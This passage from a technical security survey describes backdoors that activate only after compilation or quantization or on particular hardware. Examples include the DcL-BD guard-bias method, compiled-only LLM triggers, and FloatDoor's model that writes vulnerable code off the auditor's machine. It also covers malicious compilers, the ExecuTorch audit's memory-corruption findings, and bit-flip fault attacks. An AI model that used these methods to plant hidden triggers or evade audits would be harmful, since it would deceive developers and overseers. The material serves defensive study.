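Researchers created all the poisoned models and tools described here, and their papers report no confirmed case in actual use. Liu and Yan state that they do not claim any public model is poisoned. Chen and colleagues cite real incidents to show that software supply chains are vulnerable, including a campaign against Python users that affected more than 170,000 people, but that campaign did not involve quantization. The absence of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a poisoned source model could pass any check run at full precision, and a user who got a strange answer from a 4-bit model might well blame the compression.

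## Compilers that change a model's decisions: the DcL-BD attack

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that compilation can change a model's answers in a way that an attacker can exploit. (These researchers are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built QURA.) Their attack, DcL-BD, produces a model with a trigger that works only after an official, unmodified compiler has processed the model. Developers expect quantization to change a model a little, because it changes the weights, but they usually expect compilation only to make the model faster.

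### Why an honest compiler changes the numbers

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits in a floating-point number, so it rounds after every addition, and the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

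Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a network performs millions of additions. Compilers and chips add the numbers in whichever order runs fastest, for example by splitting a long sum between processor cores. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two Nvidia chips. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905.

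Compilers also merge neighbouring operations, which saves trips to memory. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two operators. One multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds 0.3, and the other subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler TVM fuses them:

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1 × x + 0.2

The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. But with x = 10 and 32-bit rounding after each step, the original gives about 1.1999999 and the fused version about 1.2000000.

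Both versions of the calculation are legitimate, so these rounding differences are not bugs that developers can fix. Compilers do also have bugs that silently produce wrong results, which developers can fix once they find them. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) studies such bugs in the compiler of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

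Whether a compiled model C is equivalent to the original model M depends on what has to match. Chen and colleagues define three standards for classifiers:

- **Semantic equivalence:** M and C give identical scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same class for every possible input, although the scores may differ.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same class for every input in a finite sample.

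The DcL-BD researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers for two kinds of hardware and ran 100 random test images through each version. In all 18 combinations, the compiled model's scores differed from the original's by less than a millionth. None of the compiled models was therefore semantically equivalent to its original, but all of them met the observable standard because every decision matched.

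That result does not establish decision equivalence, because nobody can test every possible image. If 100 randomly chosen images all pass, a tester can be 95% confident only that the two versions disagree on less than about 3% of similar images. When Chen and colleagues later ran full test sets, compilation changed up to 0.06% of the decisions of unattacked models. A random sample of 100 would miss a fault that rare about 94% of the time. It also would not show whether the two versions agree on images constructed by an attacker.

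Sampling is nevertheless a normal way to check a compiler. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), for example, compares compiled and uncompiled outputs on five artificial workloads before reporting speedups. This check is reasonable for a speed test, but it cannot rule out a hidden change in behaviour.

### How DcL-BD turns a rounding error into a decision

The attacker publishes a trained model. A developer downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong, and compiles it for a product. In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows which compiler and hardware the developer will use and can run the same compiler.

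A difference of a millionth is normally far too small to change a model's decision. DcL-BD overcomes this by splitting the network at its first activation layer. Activation layers often use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and lets positive numbers through, so a tiny difference near zero can determine whether a signal passes.

The attacker first designs a trigger, an 8-by-8-pixel patch in the corner of the image. Training adjusts the patch's pixels until the patch produces higher values in the first part of the network than any clean image does.

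Next, the attacker runs clean and triggered images through the original and compiled versions of that first part, and looks for a channel whose output on triggered images is slightly higher in the compiled version. Suppose the trigger produces 5.000001 in the original and 5.000003 after compilation, while clean images never exceed 4. The attacker lowers the channel's bias by 5.000002, which Chen and colleagues call the guard-bias. The original now produces −0.000001, which the activation layer turns into zero, while the compiled version produces +0.000001, which the layer passes on. The channel's values for clean images stay well below zero in both versions.

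The same threshold has to work for every image, which is probably feasible because first-layer filters typically cover only a few pixels at a time. When a filter is entirely inside the patch, its input is only the trigger, so its output hardly depends on the rest of the image.

Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers to react to that faint signal, using clean and triggered images in both the original and compiled versions of the model. The training target is the attacker's label for triggered images in the compiled version and the correct label in the other three cases. A compiled program doesn't supply the gradients that training needs, so the attacker feeds the compiled first part's outputs into an uncompiled second part, which behaves almost identically to the compiled one.

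The guard-bias is essential. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the trigger worked on about 66% of images both before and after compilation, so an ordinary test with the trigger would have exposed the backdoor.

### What the attack achieved

The experiments used six image classifiers and three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel Xeon server processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics card. The ranges below span the six combinations of compiler and hardware.

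| Model and number of classes | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation | Same decision on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 | 10.39–10.80% | 100% | 99.98–100% |
| VGG16, 10 | 9.74–9.98% | 100% | 99.97–100% |
| ResNet18, 100 | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% | 99.96–100% |
| VGG19, 100 | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% | 99.92–99.98% |
| ResNet34, 200 | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% | 99.91–99.99% |
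| ResNeXt29, 200 | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% | 99.92–100% |

Before compilation, the trigger did little better than chance. The paper's abstract gives both the success rate after compilation and the agreement on clean images as 100%, but these figures are slightly too high for some models. The small disagreement on clean images would not alert a developer, since unattacked models show almost as much. The attack also lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points relative to a clean model, but a developer who has only the attacker's version cannot make that comparison.

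Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled models and clean models similar scores, as expected, because the backdoor doesn't work until the model is compiled. Chen and colleagues did not run the detectors on the compiled models. Some detectors need access that a compiled program doesn't provide, but STRIP works by altering inputs and watching the outputs, so a developer could try it after compilation.

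The attack also reached 100% on ConvNet with two further compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, and 99% on text classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. Attacks built for one combination of compiler and hardware worked unevenly on others. An attacker can also deliberately limit the attack to one combination. One version of ConvNet responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics card, but only at chance level in the other five settings. A developer who tested that model with a different compiler would not have detected the backdoor, even using the right trigger.

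Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the idea to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found the part of the network where compiled and uncompiled execution differed most consistently, rewrote a few of its weights to enlarge the difference, and retrained the later layers to act on it. The attack works only when the model is compiled and the prompt contains a trigger phrase. On yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a treatment is safe, it succeeded 85.1% of the time on average with PyTorch's compiler. When they moved the same models to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the average fell to 55.3%.

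### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also searched for inputs where compiling changes the decisions of models that nobody had attacked. They took the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that suited their test, including a Microsoft image classifier with more than 220 million downloads, and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics card.

The researchers adjusted the pixels of ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compiling the model changed which score was higher. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, continuing as long as the decision still flipped in at least 80% of trials. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

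"Backdoor" is a misleading word for these cases because nobody planted the behaviour or chose the resulting label, and the model's scores for the two competing labels were already nearly tied. The triggers are also large. In one example, the search removed 25,373 pixels, about half of an image of the usual size for such models (224 by 224). Someone who can control the other half could probably fool the uncompiled model too, using an ordinary adversarial input. The count of 31 also depends on one compiler, one graphics card and a particular search, so it doesn't measure how often users would run into the problem.

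The finding still matters because it shows that widely used models fail the standard of decision equivalence, and that the failures can come from a reusable pattern rather than one unusual image. "Compiler-sensitive inputs" would be a more accurate name.

An attacker can also create a near-tie deliberately, and the term "backdoor" then fits better. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that one chosen picture sat almost exactly between two classes. They then reordered weights and flipped a few bits until the model classified the picture differently on two Nvidia chips. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of chips that did not compute identical results. But the success rate fell as they added pictures, and the method was ineffective beyond four. DcL-BD is more dangerous because its patch works on almost any image.

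### Malicious compilers and hidden branches

DcL-BD needs a malicious model and an uncompromised compiler. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead put the attack in the compiler, modifying TVM to add a small trigger detector to any model it compiles. When the detector finds the trigger in an input, it replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The weights stay clean, so inspecting the source model doesn't reveal the backdoor, and retraining it doesn't help because compiling it would add the detector again.

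Because the detector is ordinary code, it can check for something far more specific than a yellow square. The image trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which each colour value either equals a reference value or differs from it by one brightness level. This gives 300 yes-or-no choices, too many to guess, and the patch is invisible to the eye. For text, the trigger can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for their chosen spacing and found no match. The attack worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

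An attacker could deliver ImpNet in a precompiled model, in a compiler download, or in code contributed to an open compiler to support a new chip. It is hard to find afterwards. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Recompiling the model with a trusted copy of the compiler could expose ImpNet but not DcL-BD, which relies on the trusted compiler.

An attacker can also put the extra logic in the model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these attacks and counts compiler attacks such as ImpNet as examples. A typical architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the computation graph that outputs zero until it detects a trigger, then overrides the normal result. The branch survives retraining because it doesn't depend on trained weights. In one experiment cited in the survey, an architectural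 backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after the experimenters reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, compared with under 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

Unlike DcL-BD, an architectural backdoor in the source model leaves a structure that a reviewer can see before compilation, but only 37% of the professional reviewers in one study spotted an added branch. Automated scanners help, but some of their alarms are hard to interpret. The security company Protect AI flagged a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx as containing such a backdoor, but Childress and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown that the suspicious branch can be triggered.

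### How much of this applies to edge devices

Chen and colleagues tested no phones, accelerator boards or microcontrollers. Their attack should be possible on a phone that runs a model in floating point, since compilers for phones also fuse and reorder operations. It worked better on models with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, and small devices tend to use low precision. The variety of phones makes the attack harder, because a model built to exploit one chip may not work as an attack on another. A product line with thousands of identical boards is an easier target.

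Differences between platforms are also a problem for anyone who tests a model on a server and ships it to other hardware. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise the hardware it was running on, without any trigger in the prompt. It wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of tests on an A100, but in only 15.7% on an H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. The same approach distinguished Nvidia chips from Arm server processors when the model only had to output a hidden marker.

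Many microcontrollers run networks entirely in integers, which largely removes the basis of DcL-BD. Integer addition is exact, so the order makes no difference as long as the running total stays within range. Order matters again if the total saturates, which means it stops at the largest value the hardware can store. With a maximum of 127, 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67, because the first sum stops at 127, but 100 − 60 + 50 gives 90. If the total overflows and wraps round instead, the result is wrong but the same in any order, provided that every version stores the total in the same number of bits.

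Neither should happen often. Runtimes usually add the products of 8-bit values in a 32-bit total, which can hold more than 66,000 of the largest possible products. The 78,000 parameters of the MLPerf Tiny classifier are spread over many separate sums, so each sum stays well within range unless an attacker sets an extreme bias.

Results can still differ between devices because, after each sum, the device scales the total back to 8 bits, and two chip makers' code may round that step differently. A mismatch moves a value by a whole quantization step, far more than a floating-point error. An attacker might be able to set a threshold that exploits this mismatch, but none of these experiments tested that.

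The way models are usually prepared for edge devices may also destroy the attack by accident. A threshold with a margin of about a millionth is unlikely to survive 8-bit quantization, whose steps are thousands of times larger. Loose and colleagues found that pruning 10% of the weights cut their hidden marker's success from 100% to below 1%. An attacker who expects quantization can use it as the trigger instead, as the GGUF attack does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit quantization produced the highest average success rate, 95.4%.

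### What developers can do about it

Chen and colleagues tested whether training the downloaded model further on clean data before compiling it would stop the attack. This lowered the trigger's success rate from 100% to 24.43% on ConvNet and 18.39% on VGG16, compared with about 10% for clean models. On ResNet18 it fell to 4.78%, compared with 1.10% for a clean model. They conclude that further training is not enough, partly because it needs labelled data and computing power and partly because the natural triggers persisted.

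Other results are more encouraging. Further training reduced the success rate of the attack by Wang and colleagues to 2% or less on every model, and a single training step removed at least 94% of the hardware backdoors planted by Möller and colleagues. Many developers already adapt downloaded models to their own tasks, so they may get some of this protection without extra work. None of these experiments tested a backdoor designed to survive further training.

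Adding noise to the inputs takes fewer resources but is less reliable. It lowered the average success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 85.0% to 47.1%, but made almost no difference on one model. With higher numerical precision, the attack still succeeded 77.1% of the time, but the trigger usually worked before compilation too, so an auditor who tested the trigger then would have seen the bad behaviour.

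Chen and colleagues also discuss formal verification as a defence, which uses mathematical proof to show that a compiler's changes preserve the model's meaning. Existing tools cover only some compiler changes and check for logical errors. Fusing two operators is logically correct, so DcL-BD would pass. A useful tool would have to prove a limit on the rounding difference and show that no input within the model's range comes close enough to a threshold for that difference to matter. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work. Until such tools exist, even validated middleware can activate the backdoor, because the compiler is working as specified.

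## Malformed model files: the 2026 security audit of ExecuTorch

DcL-BD works even when the compiler has no bugs. But runtimes do have bugs, and an attacker who finds one in the code that loads model files doesn't need a backdoor. Loading a malformed file can be enough for the attack to succeed, even if the model never runs.

Besides weights, a model file records the dimensions of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), the type of number it holds and the position in the file where its values start. The runtime uses these entries to calculate how much memory to reserve, where to start reading and when to stop writing. If a file describes a tensor of 1,000 numbers but contains only ten, a runtime that doesn't check the description reads the other 990 from whatever lies next in memory, which might be a recording or an encryption key. Writing too far is worse because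 it can overwrite the addresses of code that the program is about to run, and an attacker who controls what goes there may be able to take over the program.

An audit of ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and embedded devices, shows how common such mistakes can be. The security company Trail of Bits did the audit for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises security reviews of open-source software.

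### Forty-two findings in nine engineer-weeks

Three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks examining ExecuTorch's code between 12 January and 11 February 2026. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reported 42 findings: 8 of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one unrated. It attributed 32 of them to weak data validation, meaning that the runtime used values without first checking them properly.

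ExecuTorch's file format gives an attacker many options because a .pte file contains instructions as well as tensors, including instructions to run operations, move values, free memory and jump to another step. The auditors found that a jump instruction could point to itself, so a malicious model could run forever and drain the battery. They also found that the runtime didn't check that a tensor existed before freeing it. A false entry could therefore make the runtime write a zero elsewhere in memory, which could disable a security check if the zero landed in the right place.

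Some of the bugs could cause errors without an attacker. On Cadence HiFi signal processors, a matrix multiplication routine failed to clear the memory for its bias values, so an ordinary model could silently give wrong results. A developer who tested the same model on other hardware would not have seen the error.

Cygan and colleagues advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources with ExecuTorch until its validation had improved significantly. They were also "convinced" that more high-severity flaws remained. Their rate of discovery supports this, since they found almost one flaw a day over nine engineer-weeks, or about 45 working days.

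### How a bounds check can fail

Before a program reads part of a file, it should check that the part lies inside the file. In several places, ExecuTorch used a test of this form:

offset + size ≤ file size

The test works for honest files. But a 32-bit processor normally counts only up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from 0, like a car's mileage counter. Suppose a file is 96,000 bytes long and contains an entry with an offset of 4,294,967,290 and a size of 16:

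4,294,967,290 + 16 = 4,294,967,306

4,294,967,306 − 4,294,967,296 = 10

The processor compares 10 with 96,000, and the check passes. The runtime then adds the huge offset to the file's starting address, and that sum also wraps around. As a result, the runtime reads 16 bytes starting six bytes before the file, so the first six come from other memory. Other values would make it read further from the file.

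The remedy is to subtract instead of adding:

offset ≤ file size, and size ≤ file size − offset

The offset of 4,294,967,290 now fails the first comparison. The program does the subtraction only if the offset is no larger than the file size, so the result can't wrap around.

The auditors' examples mostly use 64-bit numbers, as found on phones. The limit is far higher there, but an attacker can write a number close to it just as easily. In one example, the runtime would have read data from 8,192 bytes before the start of the model. The auditors then wrote a search rule for this pattern and found 12 more checks with the same weakness.

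Chips with 32-bit processors have an extra problem. ExecuTorch's file header stores sizes as 64-bit numbers, but the loading code copied them into variables that are only 32 bits wide on these chips. A header value of 4,294,967,306 would become 10 before the runtime had added anything.

Multiplication can also wrap round, and one of the high-severity findings depends on this. ExecuTorch calculated how much memory a tensor needs by multiplying the number of elements by the size of each. A tensor with 2^62 four-byte elements needs 2^64 bytes, which a 64-bit processor stores as 0. On a 32-bit chip, a tensor of 32,768 by 32,768 four-byte elements would produce the same result.

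Cygan and colleagues built a test file with a tensor of this kind. The file specified a 64-byte buffer, which the runtime reserved. The runtime then calculated that the tensor needed zero bytes, so its size check passed. When the model ran, an operation that fills a tensor with a single value began to write 2^62 copies of that value. The first 12 fitted in the buffer. The rest overwrote neighbouring memory until the program reached an address it couldn't access and crashed.

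This flaw took effect when the model ran, but others let several malformed files crash the runtime during loading, before the model had received any input. If a device loads its model at start-up, such a file could crash it after every restart, and somebody might have to reinstall the software by hand.

### A safety check that developers could leave out

ExecuTorch stores its models as FlatBuffers, a format that a program can read without unpacking it first. This saves memory, which is useful on small devices. To find a piece of data, the program follows an offset from one part of the file to another. The FlatBuffers library includes a verifier that checks in advance that these offsets stay inside the file.

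In the audited version, an application could skip this check by requesting "minimal" verification, and a developer could leave the verifier out of the program to make it smaller. If an application without the verifier requested full verification, the runtime logged that the check was unavailable and loaded the model anyway. The auditors crashed ExecuTorch's sample program, which used minimal verification, with a 64-byte file.

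ExecuTorch can pass parts of a model to a backend, a component that runs them on a particular chip or with a particular library. The backend for XNNPACK, a library of fast operations for ordinary processors, stores its part of the model in a second FlatBuffer inside the first. Full verification of the outer FlatBuffer would not have covered the inner one, which the backend read without any verification. A false offset in the inner FlatBuffer could make the backend read data from outside the file.

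Even a file that passes the verifier can be dangerous. The XNNPACK format stores the number of a tensor's dimensions in one field and the list of dimensions in another. If the first field contains 8 and the list has three entries, each is valid on its own, but the backend reads five entries past the end of the list. In the CanSecWest 2026 talk *AI Security at Scale*, Keys identified such mismatches as a recurring problem in software that loads models, including llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite and quantization tools. A loader therefore has to check that fields are consistent with each other as well as individually valid.

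### What the developers fixed

Trail of Bits delivered a draft report on 17 February and reviewed the fixes from 27 to 29 April. The final report of 25 June lists 37 findings as resolved, three as partly resolved and two as unresolved. The resolved findings include seven of the eight high-severity flaws.

ExecuTorch now always checks that the file's first offset points inside the file, and it enables the full verifier by default. The XNNPACK backend verifies its own data. A new validation step rejects tensors whose size calculation would overflow, and the runtime stops a model that executes too many instructions. The developers also expanded their automated malformed-file tests to cover more of the code.

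| Remaining problem | Severity | Status | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can make the runtime overwrite the loaded file's own structure | High | Partly resolved | Open-source builds reject the affected files, but the team's internal builds still accept them |
| File can request huge amounts of memory | Low | Partly resolved | The runtime rejects negative sizes but has no upper limit |
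| 944 compiler warnings, mostly about conversions between number types | Unrated | Partly resolved | The team has removed only some of them |
| XNNPACK can enter an endless loop | Low | Unresolved | The team left it alone because the fault is in XNNPACK itself |
| XNNPACK backend can reserve unlimited memory for a tensor's dimensions | Low | Unresolved | The team has not agreed on a limit |

The auditors found the high-severity problem in the table while testing an earlier fix. A check had compared two sizes the wrong way round, so it accepted stored data that was too small and rejected data that was larger than necessary. In a test, this made the runtime try to write 16 megabytes past the end of a 1,896-byte block. After the developers reversed the comparison, the auditors found that the runtime could still write a model's input into the memory that held the loaded file. An attacker could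 use this to change the file's offsets after the verifier had approved them.

This is a good record for about ten weeks' work, but it doesn't show that ExecuTorch can now load untrusted files safely. The fix review covered the individual fixes and did not search the rest of the code again. The June report also repeats the advice against untrusted models and doesn't state whether the new validation is enough to withdraw it.

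### What the audit left out

The auditors could not cover all of ExecuTorch in nine engineer-weeks, so they concentrated on the C++ runtime and the XNNPACK, Vulkan, CUDA and Cadence backends. They did not examine in depth the backends for Apple's CoreML, Arm's Ethos-U accelerators for microcontrollers, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and OpenVINO. Many phones depend on one of these backends. A phone maker that uses Qualcomm's, for example, can't rely on the audit for that part of the software.

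The Python code that exports and compiles models was not a main focus either, although a malicious source model would reach that code first. The auditors searched the individual operations for known error patterns but didn't fully check all of them. They also excluded the layers that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS apps. Research on another runtime, llama.cpp, suggests this exclusion matters.

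### Crashes and code execution

Reports on model-loading flaws often mention possible code execution when the researchers have demonstrated only a crash. Keys separates four levels of evidence: a suspicion based on reading the code, proof that a loaded file can reach the faulty code, proof that the faulty memory access occurs, and a demonstrated effect. Few of the ExecuTorch findings include a demonstrated effect other than a crash.

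The clearest exception involves a different type of file, the ETRecord, which developers use to debug ExecuTorch models. The Python code that opened these files could run commands hidden inside them, and Cygan and colleagues built a file that exploited this flaw. It would have compromised the developer's computer, not the edge device, but that computer may hold the source model or have access to the signing key. ExecuTorch's developers have since fixed the flaw.

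The audit found a type of mistake that the ExecuTorch project had corrected before. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes an earlier bug that could place objects outside their allocated memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) describes another that could make two blocks of memory overlap. Both bugs arose from numbers that wrapped round during loading. Both have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but these entries, too, describe code execution only as a potential result.

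OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3148* (2026) describes a similar flaw in TensorFlow Lite. A crafted model could write outside an array and overwrite the list that the runtime's memory allocator uses to track free memory. Under certain conditions, the attacker could then write to any address. The flaw is old despite its 2026 number, and TensorFlow fixed it in version 2.8.0 and in updates to three earlier versions. Products that still contain an unpatched copy of the runtime remain exposed.

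The strongest demonstration on an edge device concerns llama.cpp, the program that runs GGUF models. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws. It examines how the program handles the sizes in GGUF files, but the two flaws it explains in detail involve timing. In both, one part of the program frees a block of memory while another part is still using it. An attacker who quickly fills that block with other data can influence what the second part does.

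One of the two flaws was in sample code for using llama.cpp in an Android app. If the user closed the chat window while the app was generating text in the background, this freed memory that the background task still needed. Tokarev and Itach filled the freed memory with their own data, redirected a function call and reported running code with the app's permissions. They describe two ways to find the addresses that the full attack needs, but don't say which they used in the demonstration. The llama.cpp project replaced the sample in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied it.

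The second flaw affects llama.cpp's web server when it is set to unload idle models. A request that arrives at the wrong moment can use the model's vocabulary after the server has freed it. The researchers made the server read from an address they controlled in about one in 100 attempts. To run code, they would still have needed to find where the program's parts were in memory and build a convincing replacement for the vocabulary.

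| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch: tensor size wraps round to zero | A victim who runs a crafted model | Overwritten memory and a crash |
| ExecuTorch: commands in a debugging file | A developer who opens a crafted file | Commands run on the developer's computer |
| llama.cpp: old Android sample | Influence over the app's inputs, and memory freed at the wrong moment | Code run with the app's permissions |
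| llama.cpp: web server | Network access to a server that unloads idle models | A memory read from a chosen address |

None of these reports demonstrates a malformed model file that runs an attacker's code on an edge device. A skilled attacker may need little extra work to build one, since controlled writes to memory are a common starting point for such attacks. The attack would still have to work with a particular device's memory layout and protections. Developers should fix these flaws promptly, but the number of "high-severity" findings is a poor measure of how many devices an attacker could take over.

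The two projects also responded differently. When Tokarev and Itach checked on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws they had found were still unpatched, including the one in the server. They had begun reporting problems in July 2025, and by their account the maintainers closed several reports without a fix. The maintainers closed the Android reports the day they arrived, apparently because the rewrite had already removed the old code. The researchers have published their own patches for the remaining five flaws, so a company that builds llama.cpp into a product can apply them without waiting for the project.

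### What validated middleware would require

These cases show that validated middleware starts with a specification that sets limits. Two of ExecuTorch's remaining problems persist because the format allows sizes without an upper bound, and the developers can't reject a size as too large until someone sets a limit. The right limit depends on the device. A 100-megabyte request may be normal on a phone, but it can't be valid on a microcontroller with 0.38 megabytes of RAM.

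Verification then has to be mandatory, and every backend has to verify its own data. ExecuTorch made verification optional to save space, which matters on a small chip. A compromise is to permanently build in the checks that need the fewest resources, as ExecuTorch now does for the first offset, and to refuse a model if an application asks for a check that the runtime doesn't have.

Projects also need to enforce the use of safe arithmetic. ExecuTorch already had functions that detect integer overflow, and its basic memory allocator used them. A second allocator replaced that code with its own version, without the checks, which led to another of the high-severity findings. Standard scanning tools found little, but the auditors' custom search rules found 26 further variants of known flaws. Running such rules on every change would stop programmers from reintroducing the same mistake.

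Continuous fuzzing repeatedly runs a program on slightly damaged files and records when it fails. ExecuTorch already had some fuzzing tests, but a fairly simple new one contributed to 23 of the 42 findings. Only two of the eight high-severity flaws are among those 23, because a random change to a file rarely produces the exact numbers that cause an integer overflow. One finding also hindered the fuzzing, because files that triggered enormous memory requests stopped the program before the test could reach the code after that point. Fuzzing therefore has to be combined with code review.

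Cygan and colleagues also suggest writing the next generation of the library in a memory-safe language, such as Rust. A Rust program normally stops when it tries to read or write outside an array. This turns a possible takeover into a crash, which is a large improvement, although repeated crashes can still make a device such as a doorbell camera unusable. Rust would protect only the parts written in it. The Android app in the llama.cpp case used Kotlin, another memory-safe language, but the flaw was in the C++ code underneath. A new ExecuTorch that still called XNNPACK or a chip maker's C++ library would have the same weakness.

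The 2026 audit also needs to be repeated, because it examined one version of ExecuTorch and, as the reversed comparison shows, correcting one flaw can expose another. A buyer who wants validated middleware should ask which version and backends the auditors examined and what has changed since.

### When the model is part of signed firmware

A microcontroller often has its model compiled into the firmware, as with the small image classifier from MLPerf Tiny. If the device checks a signature on that firmware, an attacker can't simply send it a malformed model. Cygan and colleagues rated the flawed size check in ExecuTorch's loader for built-in models as low severity because they assumed that such models usually come from a trusted source. They rated almost the same mistake in the loaders for separate files as high severity.

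The attacker then has to act before the developer signs the firmware. A developer who downloads a finished .pte file and builds it into the firmware would sign the malformed file too. Downloading a source model and converting it locally is safer, because the converter writes the sizes and offsets itself. A dishonest conversion service could still insert false values.

Two things can weaken this protection. Some makers update the model separately from the firmware, and each of those updates needs its own signature. A signature also doesn't cover the data that the device processes. The auditors found that ExecuTorch's code for reading audio files didn't check the length given in the file's header, so a 48-byte recording with a stated length of one megabyte made the code read far past the end of the file. A voice-controlled device that accepts audio files from outside could have had this problem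 even if its firmware was signed.

With a fixed model, the developer can run the full verifier and tools that detect memory errors on a computer before signing, then leave the verifier out of the firmware to save space. The test has to use the device's integer sizes and memory limits, since an offset that is harmless on a 64-bit computer may wrap around on a 32-bit chip. The test covers only the file that the developer signed. If an attacker later changes the model's bits in the device's memory, neither the verifier nor a signature check at start-up will detect it.

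## Changing stored weights bit by bit: memory-fault attacks on deployed models

An attacker can alter a model after the device has verified its file at loading. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, loaded image classifiers onto a USB accelerator, confirmed that each one worked, and fired a single electromagnetic pulse at the chip while it was idle. In 18 to 29% of trials at a sensitive spot, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until they reloaded the model, though the accelerator kept returning answers as usual.

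### How memory faults arise

Phones, larger boards and servers mostly hold a model in DRAM while it runs. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, and opening a row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak a little of theirs. The memory normally refreshes every row before enough leaks to change a bit, but a program that opens the same rows thousands of times between refreshes can flip bits in the rows next to them. This technique is called Rowhammer. The attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model, but it needs no administrator rights and no access to the data it changes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that flipping bits on one graphics card required opening a row at least 12,300 times within one refresh cycle. Many memory chips now refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but they can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open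 decoy rows as well.

An attacker with physical access to a device can cause faults in it. A brief dip in the supply voltage or an irregular clock signal can make a processor skip an instruction. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil just above the chip induces currents that can flip stored bits, even through the packaging. Lasers are the most precise of the common methods and can flip single bits, according to *DeepLaser* (2018), but the attacker first has to open the chip's package.

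### What one flipped bit does

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, it represents

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × 1.fraction

The weight 0.34 is 1.36 × 2^−2, so its exponent field holds 13, or 01101 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11101, or 29, and the weight becomes 1.36 × 2^14, about 22,300, which is 65,536 times its original value. In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, so almost every weight in a typical network is vulnerable to this flip. A flip in the fraction changes a weight by at most half its value.

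An 8-bit integer has no exponent. Its top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so a single flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, each step is 0.5/127 and the device stores 0.34 as 86. Flipping the top bit changes 86 to −42, which the device reads as −0.17, so the weight has the wrong sign but its size is still normal for that layer.

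Quantized models also contain a few numbers with more bits. The .tflite format stores biases as 32-bit integers, so flipping the top bit of a bias changes it by 2^31 steps. The step for a bias is the input's step times the weight's step, so if the input's step is 0.1, the flip changes the bias by about 845,000.

| Stored number | Value before | Value after the most harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point weight | 0.34 | 1.2 × 10^38 |
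| 16-bit floating-point weight | 0.34 | 22,300 |
| 8-bit integer weight | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| 4-bit integer weight | 0.36 | −0.21 |
| 32-bit integer bias | 0.34 | −845,000 |

### Does compression make a model more fragile?

Both the arithmetic and most experiments indicate that a single bit error in a weight does less harm in a low-precision model than in a higher-precision one. In simulations reported in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), flipping the top exponent bit of one random floating-point weight ruined the image classifier ResNet-18, while 100 random flips in a quantized version lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. By contrast, Li and colleagues argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that single bit errors can do disproportionate harm to low-precision models because each number has fewer bits.

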